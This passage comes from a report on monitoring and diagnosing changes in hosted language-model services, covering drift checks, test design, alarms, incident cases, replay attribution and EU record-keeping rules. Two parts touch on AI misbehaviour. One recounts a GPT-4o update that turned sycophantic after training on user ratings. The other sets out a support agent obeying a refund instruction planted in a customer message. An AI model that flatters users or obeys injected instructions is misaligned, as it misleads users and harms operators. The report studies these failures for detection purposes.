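It is therefore unclear how many of the 37 mattered to users. In at least one case the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, probably because of a minor edit to the software that converts tokens into text. The strict rule would also have missed many of the small changes the method detected in the laboratory.

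### When the interface returns only text

Chauvin and colleagues could reach 710 endpoints through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, but only 23% of them returned log probabilities. For the others, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses only the first token of the answer.

One way to detect changes in a hosted model is to use border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. At temperature zero, a model outputs its top-ranked token, so most prompts produce the same first token every time. With a border input, tiny variations in processing change which token ranks highest, so the first token varies between runs. Even a small change to the weights can break the tie, after which the model produces the same first token every time.

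The examiner sends many one-token prompts three times each and keeps five that produce more than one answer. Fifty further answers to each of the five serve as the reference. To check for a change later, the examiner requests three new answers to each prompt and compares the share of each token, $q_i$, with its share in the reference, $p_i$:

$$\text{distance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

Suppose a prompt produced "A" 26 times and "B" 24 times in the reference, and now produces "A" in all three new answers. The distance is 0.48. This result alone is weak evidence of a change, because an unchanged model would give three matching answers about a quarter of the time. It would do this on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks.

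On a larger set of altered models, this method reached an AUROC of 0.90, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The best competing method that reads only text cost $67 a year to reach 0.88. The researchers found at least one border input for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because they also hid the first token.

They also monitored 53 endpoints every day for 23 days, and eight of them showed a lasting change. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes, in which the host redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct to Ministral-3-14B, a different model. The overall rate was about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study. The endpoints and alarm rules differed, though, so this is weak evidence that changes have become more frequent.

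Both methods react to any systematic change, including a move to new chips that no user would notice. An alarm doesn't show whether the answers have become worse, more biased or more often false. The absence of an alarm is also limited evidence that the service is unchanged, because a provider could shorten its answers at busy times without affecting the first token. These checks are most useful as a cheap way to decide when to test the answers themselves.

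### Rescoring a fixed set of real tasks

For the maintenance assistant, that test would take five steps:

1. **Collect questions.** The company takes real questions from its logs and has an expert write the correct answers. It adds questions that the manuals don't answer, and pairs that differ only in the technician's name or in whether the technician suggests a wrong value.
2. **Save the whole prompt.** This includes the standing instructions, the retrieved pages and the settings. Sending the same pages each time keeps changes in the manuals out of the comparison.
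3. **Run the test on a schedule.** The company also runs it after every announced update and every alarm.
4. **Keep the scoring fixed.** If a language model grades the answers, it should be one whose weights the company stores, because a hosted judge can change too.
5. **Compare the results by question and by type of error.**

A repeated test of this kind revealed that Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged twice as many genuine references in September 2026 as in May. Such a large change is easy to detect. Suppose the assistant's error rate rises from 5% to 7%, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise with a 5% false alarm rate. If it uses different questions in each round, the number it needs per round is:

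$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.07 \times 0.93\right]}{(0.07-0.05)^2} \approx 2{,}200$$

With 200 questions per round, it would detect the rise only about 13% of the time. Repeating the same questions can help a great deal, because the company can then apply McNemar's test to the questions whose result changed. The saving depends on how stable the answers are:

| Design | Right before, wrong now | Wrong before, right now | Questions needed |
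|---|---|---|---|
| Different questions each round | not applicable | not applicable | 2,200 |
| Same questions, unstable answers | 6% | 4% | 1,960 |
| Same questions, stable answers | 3% | 1% | 780 |

An overall error rate can also hide a dangerous change. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test questions concern torque values. If errors on these rise from 5 to 20 while errors on the other 900 fall from 45 to 30, the total stays at 50. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) reports exploratory evidence from several model versions that tests aimed at particular risks can find regressions that overall scores miss. It recommends blocking an update until the model passes such tests. A customer can delay an update this way only while the provider still offers the old version.

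Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) make the related argument in *RADE* that an average gives equal weight to a badly rewritten meeting note and an unauthorised action on a customer's account, although the second does far more damage. The company should therefore set a separate, lower limit for errors that could injure someone or destroy a pump.

Cost limits how often anyone can run such tests. One public project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Most companies could afford that, but the cost grows with the number of questions and the length of the answers.

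### Alarms that allow for continual checking

Weekly tests accumulate false alarms, just as the lender's monthly drift tests do. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends sequential alarms, which take repeated checking into account. The company gives each interaction a score $Z_t$, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and combines all the scores so far into a statistic $W_t$. The alarm goes off at the first time $\tau$ when the statistic exceeds a threshold $b$:

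$$\tau = \inf\{t \geq 1 : W_t(Z_1,\ldots,Z_t) > b\}$$

The company chooses $b$ to limit false alarms over the whole period of monitoring, and not separately for each check.

To detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 7%, $W_t$ can start at 1 and be multiplied by 0.07/0.05 = 1.4 for each wrong answer and by 0.93/0.95 ≈ 0.98 for each right one. While the error rate stays at 5%, $W_t$ tends to shrink, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the company checks it. If the error rate is 7% from the start, $W_t$ reaches 20 after a little over 800 graded answers on average.

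This version is slow to detect a change that comes late. After 1,000 answers at the old error rate, the product will typically have fallen to about 0.03, and returning to 1 then takes about 900 answers at the new rate. The cumulative sum method, which the lender could use on its monthly error rates, avoids this by resetting the product to 1 whenever it falls below 1.

With a threshold of 100, false alarms would be roughly 30,000 graded answers apart, or more than two and a half years if the company grades 30 answers a day. At that rate, the company would detect a rise to 7% after about 1,000 answers, or a month, and a rise to 15% after about 140 answers, or five days.

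These estimates hold only if the company draws each day's questions at random from its fixed set, so that every answer has the same chance of being wrong until the model changes. Answers from live conversations don't meet this condition. Xie points out that users adapt to earlier responses and the retrieved sources change, so a threshold calculated for independent answers may give more false alarms than expected.

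Xie also warns that earlier guarantees may no longer hold after an alarm. For example, if the assistant withholds answers whose token probabilities fall below a threshold, the company would need new labelled answers to recalibrate it.

### Which signals caught real cases

OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of several changes that made their products worse:

| Case | What missed it | What revealed it |
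|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o becomes sycophantic, April 2025 | Offline tests and a trial with users | Some expert testers' doubts before launch, then early usage and user feedback |
| Server faults affect Claude, August and September 2025 | Benchmarks, spot checks and small trial releases | User reports |
| Changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026 | Internal use and the first evaluations | User reports, then broader evaluations |

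These cases probably make user reports seem more effective, relative to testing, than they really are, because companies rarely write publicly about faults that their tests caught before release.

In the first case, described in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing a GPT-4o update on a Friday. By Sunday, it could see from usage data and user feedback that the model was too sycophantic, and it began a full rollback on Monday. Before the launch, offline tests had looked good and users in a small trial had seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results.

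None of the launch tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI believes that a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the sycophancy. A check that relies on the same signal as the training can easily miss the same faults. The trial also used these user ratings, so a model that had learned to please users would tend to do well in it.

The Claude faults of 2025 were harder to find because they affected only some requests. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the first began on August 5, when 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers. A customer who sent one test prompt an hour would have reached a wrong server about once in five days, so the daily averages of their test results would hardly have changed. After a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic, the share of misrouted requests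 reached 16% in the worst hour. Users who reached a wrong server were likely to stay on it, so some had serious problems while others had none.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August. Its evaluations had missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which Claude had performed badly. Another fault sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A simple program can detect such characters, and Anthropic has since added a check for them to its release process.

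The 2026 case involved the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in its coding product, none of which affected the API, the interface other companies use to call the model. Tracking log probabilities or border inputs through the API would therefore not have detected these changes.

- **Lower default effort.** Anthropic's tests had found slightly lower performance and much shorter waiting times, and it judged the exchange worthwhile. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change after about a month.
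- **Lost reasoning.** Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it did so again on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The bug passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause.
- **An instruction to be brief.** Weeks of internal testing found no loss from a new limit on the length of answers. Anthropic later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

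A fixed set of single questions, like the one for the maintenance assistant, would have missed the second change, because the fault appeared only after a long pause in a conversation. The company should include a few long conversations with pauses in its tests and run them through the complete product.

User complaints don't always lead to a clear fault. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes OpenAI's investigation of reports that its coding agent Codex was getting worse. The team found several small problems and some shifts in behaviour, but no single large fault that would explain a steady decline. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the user johnzfitch reports that one fault shipped at the start of October 2025, and that they traced its cause in January 2026, more than two months after OpenAI published its findings. This is the user's own account, and it doesn't establish how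 many complaints that fault caused.

User reports can also conflict with measurements. In its system card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic notes that some feedback from pilot users did not match its measured trends. It doesn't say which feedback, but users complained of overconfidence, while one evaluation found a tenfold reduction in overconfidence since Opus 4.7. Both could be right, because users judge a model on their own tasks and seldom give two versions the same prompt.

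If the maintenance company stores each technician's report with the time, the full prompt, the answer and the model identifier, it can resend the prompts and check whether the fault recurs. If complaints rise relative to the number of questions asked, the company should run the fixed test early, even if no automatic alarm has gone off.

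## Tracing a failure back to its source

Suppose graded samples show that the maintenance assistant now gets 12% of technicians' questions wrong, up from 4% in spring. Since then the company has moved to a newer model, the technicians have started asking about a new range of pumps, and someone may have updated the language model that grades the answers. The company should begin with the explanation that is cheapest to test:

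1. Check whether the measurement has changed.
2. Rerun stored cases, changing one component at a time.
3. Estimate how much performance each possible repair would regain.
4. If the fault lies in a model whose training data is available, look for its source there.

### Checking the measurement first

A new judge model, a new scoring prompt or an outdated answer key can raise the measured error rate even when the answers are no worse. For example, if the manufacturer changes a torque specification from 45 to 50 Nm and nobody updates the key, the judge will mark correct answers as wrong.

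The simplest test is to have the current judge regrade 500 answers from the spring. Those answers haven't changed, so if the judge now marks 7% of them wrong instead of 4%, a change in the judge probably accounts for about three points of the rise.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) turns this into a continuous check. People grade a fixed set of answers once, and the current judge regrades one of them at regular intervals. If the gap between its grades and the human grades changes, the judge has changed. When the scores of live answers fall, the method waits a while for evidence about the judge before attributing the drop to the product.

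Li tested this by giving a judge a stricter scoring prompt. With 200 human-graded answers, the method identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs and the product in the other ten. On a second dataset, where the new prompt lowered the grades further, it identified the judge every time. But in half of the runs the product had become worse too, and the method reports only one cause, giving priority to the judge. The product may therefore have become worse even when the method identifies the judge, so the company should still regrade recent answers with the old judge or by hand.

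The check also needs enough human-graded answers. In a test that simulated a change of judge, the method never wrongly attributed the change to the product when it had 200 such answers and regraded one after every five live answers. With 50 answers and one regraded after every 20 live answers, it made that error in 48 of 60 runs.

Scores can also stay normal while the product gets worse. *Evaluation Blindness* examines 36 public incidents. In 19 of them, no monitoring alert fired, and people learned of the failure from an audit, a manual review or a complaint. Five of the 36 were faults in the evaluation itself. These took a median of 720 hours to detect, compared with 72 hours for the whole set, though five cases are too few for a precise estimate.

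One of the paper's examples from the training stage is a bug in TRL, a widely used open-source training library. The code averaged a value over the whole sequence where it needed a separate value for each token. Training loss and reward looked normal, and a contributor found the bug only by comparing the code with a published specification. If technicians complain while the scores hold steady, the company should have an expert grade the disputed answers before it trusts the scores.

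### Rerunning stored cases

If the judge and the answer key are sound, the company can rerun questions that the assistant got wrong. It should first rerun each one several times unchanged, because a hosted model can answer identical requests differently. *ReplayRCA*, a method described in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), uses such unchanged reruns as a placebo.

Suppose the assistant repeats a wrong torque value in 14 of 20 unchanged reruns, but in only 2 of 20 reruns with the old prompt template. The new template is very likely part of the cause. A single correct answer with the old template would have been weak evidence, because six of the unchanged reruns were also correct.

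The company can swap the model version and the retrieved pages in the same way. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, recommend testing retrieval and generation separately, because the final answer alone doesn't show which one failed. If the assistant answers correctly once the company puts the right manual page in the prompt, the search failed. If the answer is still wrong, the model ignored or misread the page. A correct answer doesn't prove that the search worked, because the model may have learned the torque in training.

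A change in the mix of questions needs a comparison between two sets of cases, since no single case contains it.

### Dividing the rise between two changes

Suppose these tests leave two suspects, the new model and the new questions. The company runs both models on the spring questions and on the current ones:

| | Spring questions | Current questions |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 4% wrong | 5% wrong |
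| **New model** | 9% wrong | 12% wrong |

The error rate rose by eight points in total, but the model's share depends on which change comes first. If the company changes the model first, the model adds five points (4% to 9%) and the questions add three (9% to 12%). If the questions change first, they add one point (4% to 5%) and the model adds seven (5% to 12%). Averaging over the two orders gives:

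$$\text{model} = \frac{(9-4)+(12-5)}{2} = 6 \qquad \text{questions} = \frac{(5-4)+(12-9)}{2} = 2$$

This average over all possible orders is called the Shapley value. The shares always add up to the total change, here eight points.

The order matters because the two changes interact. The new questions alone add one point and the new model alone adds five, which would bring the error rate to 10%, but the measured rate is 12%. The extra two points appear only when the new model answers the new questions. For example, manuals for the new pumps might give torque in foot-pounds, which the new model converts badly. Averaging over the two orders assigns half of the interaction to each change, but this split is a convention and doesn't explain why the interaction exists.

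The shares also don't measure how much a repair would help. Going back to the old model would cut the error rate by seven points, from 12% to 5%, although the model's share is only six points. A company deciding what to fix should therefore compare the current system with the same system after one repair.

Small samples make such a division unreliable. If each of the four rates comes from 1,000 answers and their errors are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 4.4 to 7.6 points for the model's share and −1.2 to 5.2 points for the interaction, so the interaction could be zero. Asking both models the same questions would usually narrow these intervals.

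The method needs more runs as the number of suspect components grows. Four components with two versions each have 16 combinations and 24 possible orders for restoring them. Restoring each component on its own first, then testing combinations of the ones that matter most, takes fewer runs.

The company also has to run the old model on the new questions before the provider retires that model. It can get the 4% from stored answers, but it needs this run to get the 5%, and without the 5% it can calculate only one of the two orders.

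### Rerunning an agent from one step

Changing one step in an agent's run can alter everything that follows. The AgentHallu tests showed that language models rarely find the faulty step when they only read the record of a run. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reruns the task instead.

In Shah's example, a customer's message to a support agent contains a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, pays it out and sends the customer a message. The software returns to each step in turn, lets the model choose again and runs the rest of the task many times. Returning to the lookup prevents some refunds even though the lookup did no harm, because the model then also repeats the later decision. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which choosing again still makes a statistically significant difference to the outcome. With few reruns,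 this rule can place the blame too early, since a real effect at a later step may not reach significance.

In this example the rule points to the decision to refund, but the developer needs to deal with the planted instruction. The developer can confirm the instruction's role by removing it from the message and rerunning the task from there. Shah's software also lets the developer change the model or a tool's result.

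Shah uses Shapley values to divide responsibility among steps that jointly cause a failure. In one synthetic test, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong. Rerunning both steps lowered the chance of failure by 91 percentage points. The method attributed 44 points to one step, 45 to the other and almost none to an irrelevant third. Shah checked the method only on synthetic cases. The demonstrations used simulated tools, which are also needed when rerunning a real agent because each rerun could otherwise repeat an action such as sending a refund.

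### Estimating what a repair would regain

The lender has a harder problem when a data feed breaks. It can see that the data are damaged, but it can't tell how much the damage matters because it doesn't yet know which recent applicants will repay. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by recreating the damage in older records whose outcomes are known.

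Suppose a failed link to another table leaves the employment history blank in 40% of new applications. The lender would take four steps:

1. **Copy the fault.** It blanks the employment history in 40% of last year's loans and fills the gaps as its live software does.
2. **Copy the change in applicants.** It gives more weight to past loans that resemble current applications, judging by features that the fault didn't touch.
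3. **Score the model.** It runs the model on these altered records and compares the predictions with the known outcomes. The result estimates current performance.
4. **Repair one fault.** It repeats the test with the employment history restored and leaves everything else as it is now.

The difference between the two results is the estimated gain from repairing fault $j$:

$$\tau_j = V(G_E,\, M_E[j \leftarrow R]) - V(G_E,\, M_E)$$

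$V$ is the model's performance, $G_E$ the current population and $M_E$ the current state of the data pipeline. The notation $[j \leftarrow R]$ means that part $j$ works as it did in the reference period.

Copying both kinds of change matters because a broken feed can look like a change in people's behaviour. One of the paper's examples is a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If a failed link sets some subscribers' listening time to zero, they look inactive even though they still use the service. Reweighting alone then gives more weight to past subscribers who had stopped listening and were more likely to leave. In a simulation of this fault, reweighting's estimate of the F1 score was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming no change. When behaviour had really changed, reweighting was off by 0.01.

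Leest and colleagues added faults to real datasets and compared the estimated gains with the true ones. The table gives the average error for accuracy, in percentage points.

| Data and fault | Assume the repair gains nothing | Copy the fault only | Copy the fault and the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, missing values | 2.62 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Loans, changed calculations | 5.49 | 1.29 | 0.57 |
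| Subscribers, missing values | 2.35 | 1.55 | 0.87 |
| Subscribers, outdated values | 1.11 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Subscribers, changed calculations | 1.09 | 0.68 | 0.43 |

The first column also equals the average size of the true effect, so the full method's error was typically about 10% to 40% of that effect. That should usually be accurate enough to decide which of several faults to repair first. The method was less consistent at estimating current performance. On the loan data, it gave the best estimates of accuracy and AUROC, but for F1 it did slightly worse than assuming no change.

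A 12-week example with five simulated faults shows how the estimates could guide repairs. In week 6, the link to profiles failed for many subscribers, but fixing it would have gained little. A fault in how the pipeline translated payment methods looked smaller but mattered more. In week 9, the most valuable repair was to correct the monetary units, but the estimate that ignored the population change put its value slightly below zero. In week 12, updating the old listening data would have lowered F1, because the model would have missed more of the people who left.

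The method also missed a sharp decline in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled. Leest and colleagues didn't establish the cause. The method assumes that people with the same unaffected features still behave as they did before, so it can't reproduce concept drift within those groups. In the main experiments, the researchers specified which faults were present. Errors grew when the researchers left some faults out, and they didn't test the effect of specifying the wrong one.

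### Tracing an answer to training data

Replay can show that a new model caused an error, but not what in the training data led to it. One way to find out is to search the data for the words of the answer. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, does this for the institute's OLMo models. It finds long passages of an answer that appear word for word in the training data, keeps the most distinctive ones and displays documents that contain them. An index built in advance lets it search trillions of tokens within seconds.

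Suppose such a tool finds "tighten the flange bolts to 60 Nm" in a superseded manual. The model may have learned the figure there or from a forum post with different wording, or it may have guessed a torque that is common for bolts of that size. OLMoTrace's developers warn against treating a match as a cause. A search without matches doesn't rule out the data as the source either, since one model learned to favour wolves from fine-tuning data that contained only numbers.

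Influence estimates come closer to the causal question, which is how the answer would change if a document had not been in the training data. For a model trained on $n$ examples, the estimated effect of removing example $z$ on the model's loss for answer $a$ is:

$$\Delta L(a) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(a)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

The two gradients $\nabla L$ describe how small changes to the weights would affect the loss on the answer and on the training example. $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, adjusts for how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If the loss is the negative log probability of the answer, a result of 0.05 means removing the example would make the answer about 5% less likely.

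The estimate does not prove which documents caused the error. The formula assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with large networks. For a model with billions of weights, $H$ is far too large to calculate in full, so researchers use approximations. If 50 documents repeat the same wrong torque, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, even though together they caused the error.

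A stronger test is to retrain the model without the suspected documents and compare it with a model retrained without the same number of randomly chosen documents. The lender can do this for its small credit model. The test is rarely practical for a large language model's pretraining, but a developer can often run it on a fine-tuning dataset. The company that rents its model can do neither and has to ask the supplier.

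### Records to keep, and what EU law requires

All of these tests require records from before the failure. The table lists the main records beside the closest duties in the EU AI Act.

| Record | What it makes possible | Closest duty |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the training and test data, with sources and labelling rules | Tracing a bias to the sampling or the labels | Article 10: examining data for bias |
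| Model identifier and settings | Changing only the model | Article 12: automatic logs |
| Full prompt or input features | Rerunning the case | Article 12 |
| Retrieved text and its version | Separating search errors from generation errors | Article 12 |
| Output and the resulting decision | Comparing the original with reruns | Article 12 |
| Later outcome or correction | Measuring real errors | Article 72: monitoring after sale |

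Pan and colleagues add that every change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow needs a record and a new test of the parts it affects, because earlier evidence may no longer apply. They also note that incident reports don't give a failure rate unless use is measured too. For the assistant, this requires counting all the questions as well as the wrong answers.

The Act's logging duty is less specific than this list. Article 12 requires logs that support monitoring and help identify risks and substantial modifications, but it specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification. A company could probably comply without saving the retrieved page it needs to rerun a case.

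These duties apply to high-risk systems, and an amending law has delayed them. The law has been in force since July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). For uses such as credit assessment, it moved the start of the high-risk rules from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI in regulated products, the rules start on August 2, 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. By October, only one of the planned technical standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, so the lender still has no official standard for examining data or keeping logs.

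Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. The amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance* gives the European Commission until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance with a template. The credit rules start three months after that deadline, so the lender should begin keeping records without waiting for the guidance.

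The maintenance assistant is probably not high-risk, because the preamble to the European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), excludes systems meant solely to assist users from what counts as a safety function. The company still needs the same records to investigate its own failures.

### The conflict with privacy

Records detailed enough to rerun a case often contain personal data. EU data protection law requires companies to collect no more of it than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. The AI Act generally requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, but a loan can default years after approval. A lender that deleted its records after six months could not connect most decisions with their outcomes, so it needs to keep them longer and document why.

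Removing names from prompts protects people but can also remove the cause of the failure. If the assistant gave a worse answer because of a technician's name, a rerun with the name blanked out may not reproduce the problem. The company could replace each name with a code and store the key separately, with stricter access controls, so that an investigator can restore the original prompt when necessary.

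It could also delete most full prompts after a short period and keep reported failures and a small random sample for longer. The random sample is essential because reported failures alone can't show how common an error is or whether a repair broke answers that used to be correct.

Testing for bias conflicts more sharply with data protection, because it often requires data on ethnicity, religion or health, which EU law protects most strictly. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. According to the preamble of the EU's amending law, the new Article 4a extends this permission to companies that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary.

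The existing safeguards still apply. A company may use the data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. After that, the lender may be unable to repeat its original comparison if the bias returns with a later update. Before deleting the data, it should save the group-level error rates, sample sizes and test code, provided no group is so small that its figures could identify a person.
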